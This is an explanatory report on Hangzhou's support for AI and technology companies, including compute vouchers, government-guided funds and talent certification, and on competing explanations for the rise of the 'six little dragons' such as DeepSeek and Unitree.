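# Hangzhou's AI policy, its compute vouchers and the "six little dragons"

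## The six companies and the support that existed before they were famous

Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast just south of Shanghai. Its best-known company is Alibaba, the online-shopping group, and Chinese writers often call the city the country's "e-commerce capital". The city and its districts subsidise artificial intelligence (AI) companies through public investment funds, help with premises, schemes to attract skilled people, and compute vouchers, which repay part of a company's spending on rented computing power.

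In early 2025 six Hangzhou technology companies became famous together as the "six little dragons" (杭州六小龙): DeepSeek, Unitree, Game Science, Deep Robotics, BrainCo and Manycore. People in and outside China began to ask whether local policy had produced them. Any answer has to start with when and where each company began and what help was available at the time.

### The companies

| Company | Product | Founder | Founded | In Hangzhou |
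|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manycore (群核科技) | 3D interior-design software | Huang Xiaohuang, Chen Hang, Zhu Hao | November 2011, Hangzhou | From the start |
| Game Science (游戏科学) | Video games, above all *Black Myth: Wukong* | Feng Ji and colleagues | 2014, Shenzhen, by the usual account | From 2018, by the same account; Xihu district |
| BrainCo (强脑科技) | Brain–computer interfaces worn outside the skull; bionic hands | Han Bicheng | 2015, Harvard's innovation lab, United States | Headquarters from 2018 |
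| Unitree (宇树科技) | Four-legged and humanoid robots | Wang Xingxing | August 2016, Hangzhou | From the start; Binjiang district |
| Deep Robotics (云深处科技) | Four-legged robots for industry | Zhu Qiuguo, Li Chao | November 2017, Hangzhou | From the start |
| DeepSeek (深度求索) | Large language models | Liang Wenfeng | July 2023, Hangzhou | From the start |

Almost twelve years separate the oldest company from the youngest, and the products have little in common. Only DeepSeek builds general-purpose language models.

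Unitree's beginnings are the best documented, because the company had to disclose them to investors. According to 宇树科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its Shanghai listing, Wang Xingxing registered the company on 26 August 2016 as its only shareholder, with a registered capital of 100,000 yuan. He paid in 30,000 yuan of this in April 2018 and the other 70,000 in December 2021, as the company's articles allowed. The first product idea came from XDog, a robot dog from a master's project at Shanghai University. Wang worked briefly at the drone maker DJI before leaving to start the business.

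Manycore began as a design-software business. Manycore's Huang Xiaohuang had been an engineer at Nvidia, working on the CUDA software that lets graphics chips do general computing, before he returned to China (Fortune, 2026). The company's main platform, Kujiale, went on sale in 2013 and lets users produce 3D pictures of rooms. In November 2024 the company added a platform for training AI in simulated indoor spaces. Deep Robotics came out of Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, where both founders earned doctorates and Zhu Qiuguo taught. Its robots do jobs such as inspecting power tunnels in Singapore.

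Liang Wenfeng co-founded a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2015. In April 2023 the fund announced a laboratory for artificial general intelligence, and on 17 July it spun the laboratory off as DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons*, a think-tank report from March 2025 and one of the fuller English accounts of Hangzhou's policies, wrongly dates DeepSeek's founding to 2019. The error may come from the fact that High-Flyer built its first AI computing cluster that year. According to a note in the report, DeepSeek's most important operations are probably in Beijing, although Hangzhou's government celebrates the company as a local success.

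BrainCo did not begin in Hangzhou, although it is also common to read that all six companies did. World Robot Conference's *Zhejiang Qiangnao Technology Co., Ltd*, the company's own exhibitor profile, describes it as the first Chinese team to come through Harvard's innovation lab. *30秒穿戴、能写字弹琴、可用充电宝……国产仿生手,到底有多牛?* (2025), from the state broadcaster's website 央视网, reports that Han Bicheng was a 28-year-old doctoral student at Harvard in 2015 and that most of the first team were also doctoral students or researchers.

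Han has given more than one reason for moving BrainCo's headquarters in 2018. In *Six Little Dragons*, Han told Song (2025) that research and development had been going slowly in the United States. According to 央视网, Han accepted an invitation from the Hangzhou government and said the reason was China's manufacturing, because a partner factory could find a solution to a design change in a few days. BrainCo kept an office in Somerville, Massachusetts, after the move.

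Game Science is the least certain entry in the table. Feng Ji produced games at Tencent, the Shenzhen internet company, before starting the studio. He and other former Tencent developers are usually said to have founded it in Shenzhen in 2014 and opened in Hangzhou in 2018, as work on *Black Myth: Wukong* began. Those two dates are less reliable than Unitree's because they come from general accounts rather than a filing. If they are right, two of the six companies already existed when they came to Hangzhou, both in 2018.

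### How six companies got one name

The nickname came from the Chinese internet, not from an official selection or application process. *Black Myth: Wukong* had been a worldwide hit in 2024, and officials were already using the nickname by the middle of January 2025. The Jamestown Foundation cites an item from Hangzhou's investment promotion bureau dated 16 January. City leaders also acknowledged the group that month in a New Year message to local businesses.

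The name had been in use for only days when two events made it known far beyond the city. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems in written steps before answering, together with a free app. A week later the app was the top free download in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's share price had fallen sharply. On 28 January Unitree's humanoid robots danced in the Spring Festival gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year's Eve show.

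The six companies quickly drew political attention. Premier Li Qiang met Liang Wenfeng in January. In early February, at Hangzhou's first large working conference after the holiday, the party secretaries of all 13 districts announced their goals for the year, many of which referred to the six companies. In mid-February, Liang and Wang Xingxing attended a symposium on private business in Beijing with Xi Jinping, China's leader. *'Six Little Dragons of Hangzhou' usher in new era of technological innovation*, an article on the city's English-language website, presents the attendance of these two founders, born in 1985 and 1990, as a sign of a new generation. It also describes other city governments asking why such companies had not emerged locally and examining their own business climate, talent policy and investment for the answer.

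The six have never been an alliance. Song reported that their executives first shared a stage on 7 November 2025, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang. The name had caught on ten months earlier. They have since pursued stock market listings separately. Manycore listed in Hong Kong in April 2026 and Unitree in Shanghai that August, while BrainCo filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January.

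### Province, city and district

"Hangzhou's policy" covers the decisions of at least three governments: Zhejiang province, the city and the city's districts. A company deals with several of them at once. Each district has its own budget and subsidies, so two companies a few kilometres apart may qualify for different help.

Zhejiang province mostly sets direction. While Xi Jinping was its party secretary, from 2002 to 2007, it adopted "Digital Zhejiang", a plan to modernise industry through information technology, and the "Eight Eight Strategy", which paired eight of the province's advantages with an action for each. One of the advantages was its specialised local industries, and the strategy led to programmes for concentrating companies of one kind in one place. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Zhejiang's spending on research and development more than quadrupled over the period, to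 28 billion yuan. That figure probably includes company spending as well as government spending, because Chinese statistics of this kind normally count both.

In 2019 Zhejiang became the first province to adopt the "chain leader system" (链长制), which the city of Changsha had introduced two years earlier. A senior official or the head of an industry association becomes the "chain leader" for a supply chain and advocates for it inside government. A leading company becomes the "chain master" and coordinates the businesses in the chain. The system gives officials regular contact with an industry through large, established companies, and none of the six was one in 2019.

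The city funds programmes to carry out such priorities. Its emphasis on the information economy dates from 2014, when it launched the "No. 1 Project", according to *Six tech giants highlight Hangzhou's massive sci-tech potential* (2025), a state news report by Ecns.cn that the city republished. Hangzhou began to fund basic AI research in 2019. In early January 2025 it issued an action plan for the whole AI industry that prioritised computing power, large language models and applications. By then all six companies had been operating for at least a year.

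Districts control much of what a small company notices first, such as premises and rent. Binjiang is unusual because it is both an ordinary district and a high-tech development zone, with a shared administration. The prospectus of Unitree (宇树科技) shows that the office that issued the company's business licence in 2025 has both names in its title. Some help also comes from below the district level, from the managers of planned, themed business clusters that Chinese officials call "towns".

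### What was on offer before 2025

The oldest of the schemes for start-ups is Project Eagle (雏鹰计划, "fledgling eagle"), formally the Project to Cultivate Hangzhou's Science and Technology Startups, which the city launched in April 2010. The city works with incubators and accelerators, which house and coach new companies, to pick out technology businesses with high potential. It then gives them public money and other support. Recipients include companies founded by university graduates or students returning from abroad. The Jamestown Foundation gives a figure of 1,000 start-ups for the first five years, but no sum per company. The city renewed the project in September 2024, four months before the nickname spread.

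Unitree is the only one of the six companies that the foundation names as a recipient. Wang, who built XDog for a master's thesis in 2016, fits the description of a graduate founder. The foundation places Unitree among the 1,000 companies of the first five years, but that period began in April 2010 and ended in the spring of 2015, more than a year before Unitree existed. Perhaps the company joined in a later round and the two facts were confused in the retelling. The foundation's source is a national radio report of 31 January 2025, three days after the gala.

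Under Xihu district's rent relief scheme, digital content companies, including game developers, could have part or all of their rent paid for up to three years. Game Science is the recorded beneficiary. Ecns.cn attributes its rent subsidy to Yichuang town, while the Jamestown Foundation attributes the scheme to Xihu, the company's home district, and traces it back to the province's strategy for specialised industries. Both appear to describe the same benefit at different levels of government. Neither includes the amount Game Science received or the years the subsidy covered. The studio is usually said to have come to Hangzhou in 2018, so a full three-year term starting then would have ended in 2021, well before *Black Myth: Wukong* went on sale.

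Binjiang district has published a commitment to spend at least 15 percent of its annual budget on support for high-tech industries, but the commitment does not specify who is eligible. The foundation infers from Unitree's address in the district that the company "likely" benefited, but it does not name a grant. Ecns.cn credits a timely investment "from Hangzhou" with rescuing Unitree from financial difficulties, without naming the investor or giving a year or amount. Such an investment would also differ from a district subsidy, since the investor gets shares in return.

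In February 2025 the city committed to directing more than 15 percent of its existing industrial-policy funds to advanced and future industries. This commitment is easy to confuse with Binjiang's because the percentage is the same, but it covers a different budget and came after the six companies were famous.

The Yuhang AI Town (人工智能小镇) is a government-planned site for AI companies in Yuhang district, in the west of Hangzhou. It was in use by 20 and 21 October 2018, when Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with mixed ownership that had opened in the city the year before, held a forum there for young researchers from China and abroad. RCSSTEAP's *Participants of the Centre Invited to Attend 2018 Zhejiang Lab International Young* (2018) describes the event, to which the Beijing space-science training centre sent ten participants and an adviser. The site was therefore used early on to recruit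 scientists as well as to house companies. Zhejiang Lab has kept its standing with the national leadership, and Premier Li visited it at the end of 2024 on a trip that also included the science and technology corridor in the west of the city. The AI Town's link to the six companies is much weaker. The Jamestown Foundation and Ecns.cn both list help that individual companies received, and neither list includes a place in the AI Town.

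## What Hangzhou pays for: compute vouchers, funds and talent

Hangzhou's compute vouchers (算力券) are newer than most of the help described so far. The city introduced them in 2023 with a budget of 50 million yuan and raised it to 250 million yuan a year from 2024, according to 祝 and 郑 (2026), in *涌金楼丨这笔token账，杭州出手了*. By 2023, five of the six little dragons were more than five years old, and DeepSeek was just starting.

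AI companies need computing power to train models and to run them for customers. Most start-ups rent it from a data centre or pay a model provider by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A compute voucher repays part of this cost.

### What a company gets back

Hangzhou set the current rates in July 2024 in *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (Hangzhou General Office, 2024). A company can recover up to 30 percent of a contract for computing on Chinese-made hardware and up to 20 percent on other hardware. It can claim at most 8 million yuan a year, but the city can relax this limit for companies making foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products.

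In April 2025 the city government published a draft AI plan for comment (杭州市, 2025). The draft kept the budget, rates and cap, and would let companies combine the city's voucher with the smart voucher (智能券), a nationally funded subsidy for computing, models and data. On its own, the national voucher was worth 30 percent for Chinese hardware and 10 percent for other hardware. A company that qualified for both vouchers would get 45 percent for Chinese hardware or 25 percent for other hardware, which is the national rate plus 15 points rather than the sum of the two vouchers' rates.

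On a contract worth 10 million yuan, the terms work out as follows.

| Terms | Support (million yuan) | Company pays (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| City voucher, Chinese hardware | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| City voucher, other hardware | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Both vouchers, Chinese hardware, April 2025 draft | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Both vouchers, other hardware, April 2025 draft | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Highest combined rate reported for the final plan, June 2025 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

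These are maximum rates, so a company may get less. A company using Chinese hardware reaches the cap when it spends about 26.7 million yuan with the city's voucher alone. With both vouchers, it reaches the cap at about 17.8 million, if the cap covers the combined sum, as the draft's wording suggests. The yearly budget would cover about 31 companies at the cap.

The rates also favour Chinese chips. With the city's voucher alone, a company could choose Chinese hardware priced about 14 percent higher than foreign hardware and still have the same final bill. Under the draft's terms, using both vouchers raises that margin to about 36 percent. The vouchers therefore support the Chinese chip industry as well as start-ups, and these aims can conflict if a company's software runs better on foreign hardware.

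The draft extended the subsidy beyond computing. Companies that paid to use a model registered with the national regulator could recover up to 30 percent of the cost from the city, or 45 percent with the national voucher. Districts call this kind of subsidy a model voucher (模型券). The national voucher also covered 30 percent of spending on buying or processing data, which other schemes subsidize through a corpus voucher (语料券).

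### From contract to payment

Under the 2024 measures, the computing must come from a data centre that fits the city's development plan or from a partner in the city's scheme for matching buyers with sellers. The voucher goes to the company that uses the computing. Universities and research institutes can claim the national voucher, but only companies can claim the city's. The city's voucher covers rented computing, so it would not have covered the computing cluster that DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, built with its own chips in 2019.

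Under the draft, Hangzhou would calculate the subsidy from the costs a company actually incurs under its contract, so a company that signs a large contract but uses little of it should not receive a large payment. Neither the 2024 measures nor the draft specifies which invoices or usage records a company must show, who audits them or how soon the city must pay. The draft proposes a city platform that would allocate computing, settle transactions online and redeem vouchers quickly. The platform could also check claims against its own sales records.

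The city and its districts share the cost of the city's voucher, while national money pays for the national one. A company that qualifies for similar support from several levels of government generally gets only the most generous. The combined rates for the two vouchers are an explicit exception.

Subsidies that reimburse past spending are of limited use to a company that cannot afford the first bill. Binjiang district has tried to make support easier to get. In March 2026 it announced a 60 percent computing subsidy for "one-person companies", very small businesses that rely on AI to do much of the work. Registered companies do not need to apply. The district's system connects to Alibaba Cloud, and the subsidy arrives as credit in the company's account there.

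*算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵 高新区（滨江）为“AI+OPC”算好“减负账”* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026) reports the experiences of two recipients. Pan Yuanbin's video-generation company moved from Shanghai in August 2026 and had its credit by 22 October. It has a core team of eight, so the district evidently interprets "one-person" loosely. Chen Yufeng's company, which uses AI to draft tender documents, received a first credit of a little over 20,000 yuan the same month. It spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing.

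### What changed in the final plan

The city released the final plan on 4 June 2025. *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025), on the city's news website, puts the voucher budget at 1 billion yuan over four years and the combined subsidy at 60 percent.

The budget comes to 250 million yuan a year, the same as in the draft. The four years are probably 2024 to 2027, since the 2024 measures had already set that yearly sum and both they and the draft were to run until the end of 2027. If so, the final plan added nothing to the city's voucher budget. *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025), on the city's English-language website, puts the programme at 10 billion yuan. This is almost certainly a translation error, because Chinese writes 1 billion as 10 units of 100 million (10亿).

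For a company that can get the higher rate, the rise from 45 to 60 percent increases the maximum support on the 10 million yuan contract from 4.5 million to 6 million yuan. If the draft's cap was kept and applies to the combined sum, a company would now reach it after spending about 13.3 million yuan.

The source of the extra 15 points is less clear. The simplest reading is that the two vouchers now add up in full, with 30 percent from each. But a company could also reach 60 percent if its district matched the city's 30 percent. Shangcheng, a district in the old centre of Hangzhou, proposed such a match in its draft *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施* (2025), which would add a payment equal to the city's, up to 5 million yuan per company a year. Under this second reading, the district would pay the other 30 percent, and only companies in districts that offer a match would receive it.

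### What the districts have paid

The 250 million yuan is a budget, and the city-wide total of vouchers paid does not seem to be public. The best payment figures come from Xihu district, which in March 2025 became the first district in the city to offer its own compute and model vouchers. *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (项, 胡 and 郑, 2026) reports 16.6 million yuan in district computing subsidies since 2024, across 75 awards to small and medium-sized companies, with a company counted twice if it received support twice.

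The average award is about 221,000 yuan, far below the city's 8 million cap. One company, the weather-forecasting business Mitatan (米塔碳), received 1.47 million yuan in 2025, nearly 9 percent of the total. Computing is also a small part of what Xihu spends on AI companies. By the time of the report, at the start of October 2026, the district had paid out more than 300 million yuan that year in AI subsidies of all kinds, from all levels of government.

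The district recently transferred 26.85 million yuan in compute vouchers for open-source communities, which offer developers free models, data and computing. This was more than it had given in all 75 awards combined. Alibaba started the district's largest open-source community, ModelScope (魔搭), which has more than 29 million registered developers. The money may reach many people who would never sign a computing contract, but it is harder to trace than a payment to a single company.

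In September 2026 the city extended its support to individuals. People working in its 35 start-up parks for university students and recent graduates could collect a card worth about 500 yuan, with 10,000 points for Qwen Office, an Alibaba product that writes reports, analyses data and builds web pages. They needed only proof of working in the park, and cards were limited to one per person, first come, first served (张, 2026, *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单*). The city's talent service centre, which ran the pilot with Alibaba, estimated that a ten-person start-up commonly spends several thousand yuan a month on tokens, so ten cards would cover roughly one month.

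The card can't be used for other companies' models. One founder who makes short AI dramas told 张 that OpenAI's models took up about 70 percent of spending. The card may go further for lighter users. Mo Zhuorui, whose company was eight months old, said in *别人发月饼，杭州送算力！35个大学生创业园 发放千问办公Token卡* (沈, 2026) that 500 yuan of tokens could do a lot of the company's analysis, research and accounting. Shangcheng has also been moving from compute vouchers to tokens for 10,000 developers, as *从算力券到全民token普惠 上城为万名开发者降低AI使用门槛* (刘, 朱 and colleagues, 2026) reported.

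### Who gains from a voucher

The vouchers may go to many companies that would have bought the computing anyway. Economists call the extra activity that a subsidy causes its additionality. If a company would have spent 10 million yuan on computing regardless, a 3 million yuan voucher saves it money but adds no computing. The voucher's design makes this more likely, because a company must already have a contract and the money to pay for it.

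The two Binjiang companies show how hard it is to tell. Chen's business already had positive cash flow before its first credit, so it would presumably have kept paying for computing without the subsidy. Chen plans to spend the savings on improving the product, which would be an additional effect, but a count of vouchers wouldn't record it. Pan's case for the subsidy is stronger, because computing makes up almost 90 percent of the company's operating costs, and a 60 percent discount on failed experiments could plausibly lead it to run more of them. Pan also said the company had looked at other cities before choosing Hangzhou, but if the subsidy helped attract it, Shanghai lost some of what Hangzhou gained.

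Part of the money may also go to the companies that sell computing. Suppose a provider raises the price of a contract from 10 million yuan to 11 million because it knows the city will repay 30 percent. The voucher is now worth 3.3 million yuan, but the customer pays 7.7 million instead of 7 million. The provider therefore gains 1 million yuan of the subsidy. Even without a price rise, credit that works only on Alibaba Cloud brings the company customers who might have gone elsewhere. Binjiang's companies have asked for a wider choice of models, and 孟 and colleagues report that the district plans to add more.

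Competition between providers should limit such price rises, and Hangzhou has been adding computing quickly. According to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025), the city planned to double its AI computing capacity from 25 to 50 EFLOPS during 2025. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. By late July 2026 it had more than 120 computing centres and about 56 EFLOPS, the most in Zhejiang, as 胡, 张 and colleagues (2026) reported in *杭州打造平台助算力产业低碳转型*. The city also subsidises this growth, offering interest subsidies of up to 10 million yuan a year to a company building a large computing centre. More supply should push prices down, but the city's defence of the scheme has not included the price data needed to tell whether they have fallen by as much as the vouchers cost.

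Officials respond that the money lets small companies take risks they would otherwise avoid. A member of Xihu's finance bureau told 项 and colleagues that the subsidies had a leverage effect and were closer to "making blood" than to a transfusion. The talent centre argued that computing costs stop people with ideas before they start. This argument is reasonable for small awards to new companies, which the Xihu average suggests receive much of the district money, but weaker for an 8 million yuan payment to a company that can afford a 27 million yuan contract. Xihu also points to its AI industry's revenue, which rose 27.2 percent to 91.8 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026. But 16.6 million yuan over more than two years is tiny beside that figure, and the growth alone doesn't show that vouchers caused it.

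### Investment funds and large grants

The largest figure in the plan is 100 billion yuan for AI, 400 times the yearly voucher budget. In the draft, this was Hangzhou's target for the total size of industrial funds investing in AI-related fields, so the city's English-language reports are misleading when they describe it as a single fund. The city expected to reach the target by using its "3+N" group, three parent funds and the various funds beneath them, to attract private and bank money.

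These are government-guided funds, in which public money goes in first to attract other investors, so the target counts private money as well as public. It also counts money that funds have raised but not yet invested. "AI-related" is broad enough that a robot maker or a chip company could qualify, and a fund could reach the target without making many new investments in start-ups.

The draft's proposed Runmiao fund (润苗, "nurturing seedlings") would suit young companies better. It would buy shares directly in local AI start-ups with substantial technology of their own, with an emphasis on early, small and long-term investments. The city was still proposing the fund in April 2025, so it cannot have financed the rise of the six companies.

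Most early-stage companies fail, and officials who invest public money in them may be blamed for the losses. The draft proposed exploring rules that would excuse fund managers from liability for some failed investments. It also planned an AI section in a separate talent fund that would accept "high-risk, non-consensus" projects. These measures could matter more than the size of the funds, but a proposal to explore an exemption gives managers little protection until the city specifies which losses it covers.

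City-owned investors also help companies find customers. The Hangzhou Financial Investment Group has published lists of 292 needs from government and companies and 362 technologies that companies can offer, according to a special page in the provincial newspaper (郑宸, 2025, *杭州金投：探索“人工智能创新发展第一城”的杭州路径*). The lists show possible deals rather than completed ones.

Foundation-model developers can get the biggest grants, up to 50 million yuan each towards training costs. The draft required developers to own their core technology, register the model under national rules and show through an independent evaluation that the model's performance was among the best in the world. It also offered up to 5 million yuan each for as many as ten industry-specific models a year. The final plan kept the 50 million yuan maximum, according to both of the city's reports.

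Such tests favor companies that have already succeeded. The draft also names DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as models around which the city wanted to build its open-source community. DeepSeek's success was therefore shaping Hangzhou's AI policy by April 2025, regardless of how much the policy had helped the company.

### Talent

Hangzhou subsidises companies that hire skilled people and also pays such people to move to the city. The draft offered salary support of up to 600,000 yuan a year for senior foreign experts and up to 5 million yuan for start-up projects led by highly qualified people returning from study abroad. Leading AI scientists would receive three years of support at the highest rate, and the city's main talent programme, the West Lake Pearl Project, would reserve places for AI.

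Hangzhou also lets selected AI companies award official talent status to their own staff, under a policy called "the company certifies, the government accepts" (企业认定、政府认账). Chinese cities give this status to people they want to attract, and it can bring help with housing and other services. The usual criteria favour degrees, prizes and job titles, which a good young programmer may not have. As evidence of ability, the draft policy listed pay, use of a person's code by others, open-source contributions and experience training models on thousands of chips.

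Letting companies certify talent fits the way AI companies hire better than a list of degrees does. It also lets them hand out something valuable at public expense, so they have little reason to be strict. The city keeps some control by choosing which companies can certify people. It had already said in its 2024 measures that it would give promising AI companies this authority, about six months before the "six little dragons" nickname appeared.

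### Light enforcement

Some of what Hangzhou offers costs it almost nothing. The draft repeats a local-government slogan, "no disturbance without cause, a response to every request" (无事不扰、有求必应), which means officials should leave companies alone unless there is a problem and help when asked.

Hangzhou takes the same approach to AI safety. Its draft proposed exploring a "development first" system of AI safety governance, with observation and tolerance periods for new technologies and businesses. During these periods, companies would have room to experiment while regulators watched new products and adjusted their oversight as risks became clearer. The draft also called for standards on data, algorithms, network security and content. It did not specify how long a tolerance period would last, which violations it would cover or what harm would end it, so companies could not tell from the draft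 what conduct would be tolerated.

Developers have to register public generative AI services with the national internet regulator. Hangzhou cannot exempt them, but it offers up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of the evaluations involved. For robots, the city has legislation as well as plans. Its regulation to promote the embodied-intelligence robot industry took effect in May 2025 and covers machines such as Unitree's.

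## Four explanations of why these companies are in Hangzhou

Most of the AI measures Hangzhou now advertises date from 2023 or later, when five of the six companies were already in the city. People who credit the government therefore point to older public spending, or to the way local officials treat business. Others credit private companies and Zhejiang University. A sceptic can reply that people look for a common cause only because Chinese internet users grouped six successful companies under one name.

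### Long public investment

In a March 2025 Jamestown Foundation report on the six companies, Sunny Cheung argues that their success rests on decades of support from the province, the city and its districts. This support included provincial research spending under Xi Jinping, start-up subsidies and officials assigned to supply chains. Young technology companies could therefore find money, premises and official contacts that earlier governments had spent years putting in place.

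Cheung documents the programmes well, but mostly infers their effect on the six companies.

| Support | What Cheung documents | What Cheung infers |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial research spending, 2002–2007 | It more than quadrupled | It helped companies that started 4 to 16 years later |
| Project Eagle, from 2010 | A radio report names Unitree as a recipient | The help contributed to Unitree's success |
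| Xihu district's rent relief | Digital content companies could get it | It contributed to Game Science's success |
| Binjiang district's high-tech budget | At least 15 percent of yearly spending | Unitree "likely" benefited, because its headquarters are there |
| Officials assigned to supply chains, from 2019 | Zhejiang adopted the system | The system helped the city's new technology companies |

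Cheung does not identify any specific support for DeepSeek, Deep Robotics, BrainCo or Manycore. DeepSeek is the most important omission because the report opens with the company's R1 model.

*Are Hangzhou's tech startups changing the game?* (Sun, 2026) cites Chen Li, a researcher at the Beijing think tank Anbound, who shares this view and says that government funds draw in private capital and supply early money that the market does not. A robot maker may need years of research before it has much to sell, which puts off investors who want a quick return.

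Sheng Shihao, an adviser to the Zhejiang government, writes in *生态一旦形成，万物自然生长* (2026) that a state-owned Hangzhou innovation fund invested in Deep Robotics when the company started, and that partly government-funded investment funds backed Unitree over several rounds. The website Our China Story reports that a city fund put 20 million yuan into Unitree in 2017, when the company was short of money, and that the government arranged access to Zhejiang University's laboratory equipment. It gives no source for either claim. If true, these claims are much better evidence than a district's total budget, because they connect a particular company with help at a particular time.

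But the strongest objection also comes from Sheng, who writes that DeepSeek grew out of the city's wider network of people, companies and investors, not government planning. Sheng advises the provincial government, so he has little reason to understate its role. Subsidies also may not set Hangzhou apart from other cities. Sixth Tone's *Meet China's 'Six Little Dragons'* (2025) credits Hangzhou's rent relief with helping Game Science survive its first few years, but notes that such subsidies are common across China.

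### Service without interference

Hangzhou's own account gives more weight to how officials behave. Its slogan is "no disturbance without cause, a response to every request". The reasoning behind it, which is reasonable, is that officials cannot tell which technology will work, so they should leave technical choices to founders and help with things a government can control, such as permits, premises and introductions. Sheng recommends "prudent ignorance" (审慎无知) about technical routes and active support for basic research and education.

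The help can be ordinary. Jiang (2025), in *Hangzhou provides 'sunshine, rain and dew' for enterprises to thrive*, describes a single service point where companies can deal with government. Li Ziqiang, who runs a service centre for overseas talent in Binjiang, told Jiang that Hangzhou was the first Chinese city to put preschools inside industrial parks. 陈, 史 and 冉 (2026) reported in *浙江“小龙”为何成群来* that by July 2026 Zhejiang had let 8,448 companies decide which of their staff qualified for official talent status, and that those companies had certified 57,000 people.

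Officials do not claim that leaving companies alone was enough. According to Our China Story, Hangzhou's mayor, Yao Gaoyuan, promised companies policies with substance, "real money" and sincere service, and said the city would protect technology spending even when its finances were tight. The website also summarises an article in which Zhejiang's publicity department argued that a strong industry needs government, companies, universities and research institutes to all play a part. The official account therefore overlaps with Cheung's, but Cheung describes the supply-chain system as an extension of party-state control, while the city presents its officials as assistants.

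There is surprisingly little testimony from the six founders. Jiang writes that all six companies praise the business environment, but quotes only Unitree's marketing manager, Chu Yang. In the quotation, Chu recalls how primitive robots were in 2016 and how little interest the market had in them, but does not mention the government. Han Bicheng accepted the city's invitation to move BrainCo there, but gave China's manufacturing as the reason.

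The clearest first-hand account of government help comes from Zhu Mingming, the founder of Rokid, a Hangzhou company that makes AI glasses and is not one of the six dragons. "When we started, we were small fish," Zhu said in The Star's *The coder 'village' at the heart of China's AI frenzy* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. "But even then, the government helped out." Officials had put Zhu in touch with Rokid's earliest investors, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Such an introduction costs a city almost nothing and would never appear in a list of subsidies, but it could decide whether a start-up survives.

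The slogan is hard to disprove. If officials helped a company, they responded to a request, and if they did nothing, they avoided disturbing it. A fair test would need cases in which Hangzhou's officials held back while officials elsewhere interfered, but the city's supporters rarely give any. One statistic they do use is doubtful. Our China Story cites a 2023 World Bank report that ranked Hangzhou 12th in the world for enforcing contracts, ahead of San Francisco. But the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* rankings in 2021 and did not publish the first report in the replacement series until 2024.

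Sheng accepts that good service matters but denies that it explains the six companies. He argues that efficient offices and secure property rights help a business survive, but that many Chinese cities score well on both without producing a world-class technology company. Those cities lack patient investors, or a network through which people and ideas move between universities and companies.

### Private business, Zhejiang University and Alibaba

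If such a network distinguishes Hangzhou, Alibaba and Zhejiang University may deserve much of the credit. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told Sun that the six companies reflect "powerful spillover effects" from Alibaba. A large technology company trains engineers and managers, some of whom leave to start or join other businesses. Sheng estimates that more than 20,000 people had left Alibaba to start businesses by about 2015. He also argues that skills from online shopping carried over into AI, since a company that recommends products to millions of people learns to handle data and algorithms on a large scale.

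Xu also says that many of the six founding teams came directly from Alibaba's network, but the best-known founders had been at Tencent, Nvidia, Harvard, DJI, a hedge fund and Zhejiang University before starting their companies. Alibaba may well have supplied engineers and managers below them, but it does not seem to have supplied the founders.

Zhejiang University is a stronger explanation. Its graduates founded DeepSeek, Deep Robotics and Manycore, and Deep Robotics grew out of research there. Some reported figures overstate its role, though. Our China Story reports that 40 percent of DeepSeek's algorithm engineers came from an undergraduate AI degree that the university started in 2018. That figure is hard to believe, because the first students on a four-year course would have graduated in 2022, only a year before DeepSeek began.

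The evidence on customers is weakest. Sheng credits Alibaba with giving young companies practical uses for their technology, but names none of the six as an example. On capital, he reports that Zhejiang's private investors have a "participation rate" of 65 percent in advanced AI technology, but does not define the rate.

Zhou Kaibing, the head of Hangzhou's venture capital association, described the six founders in a speech as the fourth generation of Zhejiang entrepreneurs, after men who built businesses in car parts, drinks and the internet (reported in 吴, 2026, *“杭州现象”背后的城市密码*). He traced this tradition of private enterprise to the province's shortage of farmland, its canal trade and local schools of thought that valued commerce. None of the six founders comes from Hangzhou, and by Zhou's count only two come from Zhejiang. Zhou takes this as proof that the city welcomes outsiders, but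 it also means that most of the founders did not grow up in the culture he describes. Centuries-old geography also cannot explain why these companies appeared when they did.

This explanation is only partly separate from policy. Zhejiang University is public and answers to the national education ministry, so its graduates are a result of state investment but not of Hangzhou's AI policy. The university is also the most likely route by which the research spending of 2002 to 2007 could have reached DeepSeek. Liang, who studied there, was between 17 and 22 in those years.

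Alibaba is a private company founded in 1999, before the period where Cheung's argument begins. It later benefited from government support for online trade, including a pilot zone for cross-border e-commerce that Hangzhou set up in 2015. Rokid's story also combines private business and government help, since officials introduced the company to a private investor. Hangzhou would have had a leading university and a very large technology company even without its start-up schemes, but it is harder to tell how much those schemes added.

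### Six companies chosen because they succeeded

The other three explanations treat the six companies as a group, but the companies' products have little in common, and people grouped them only after several had become famous. No prominent commentator seems to defend this as a complete explanation, and it works better as an objection to the other three. Cheung comes closest, noting that DeepSeek's most important operations are probably in Beijing, but does not develop the point.

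Chinese cities offer help so widely that almost every successful company will have had some. Studying only the successes leaves out companies that had the same help and failed. Cheung identifies only one of the six among Project Eagle's first 1,000 start-ups. Judging whether the project worked would require comparing all 1,000 with similar companies that did not get the money.

Chance also looks more plausible once the companies that did not become famous are counted. Zhou's association lists 413 Hangzhou companies worth between US$100 million and US$1 billion. If 400 companies each had a 1.5 percent chance of becoming world-famous, about six would be expected to do so even if nothing set them apart from the rest. Chance would still not explain why Hangzhou has so many promising companies. Zhou's list had only 105 in 2018, and policy, Alibaba and the university could all have contributed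 to the increase.

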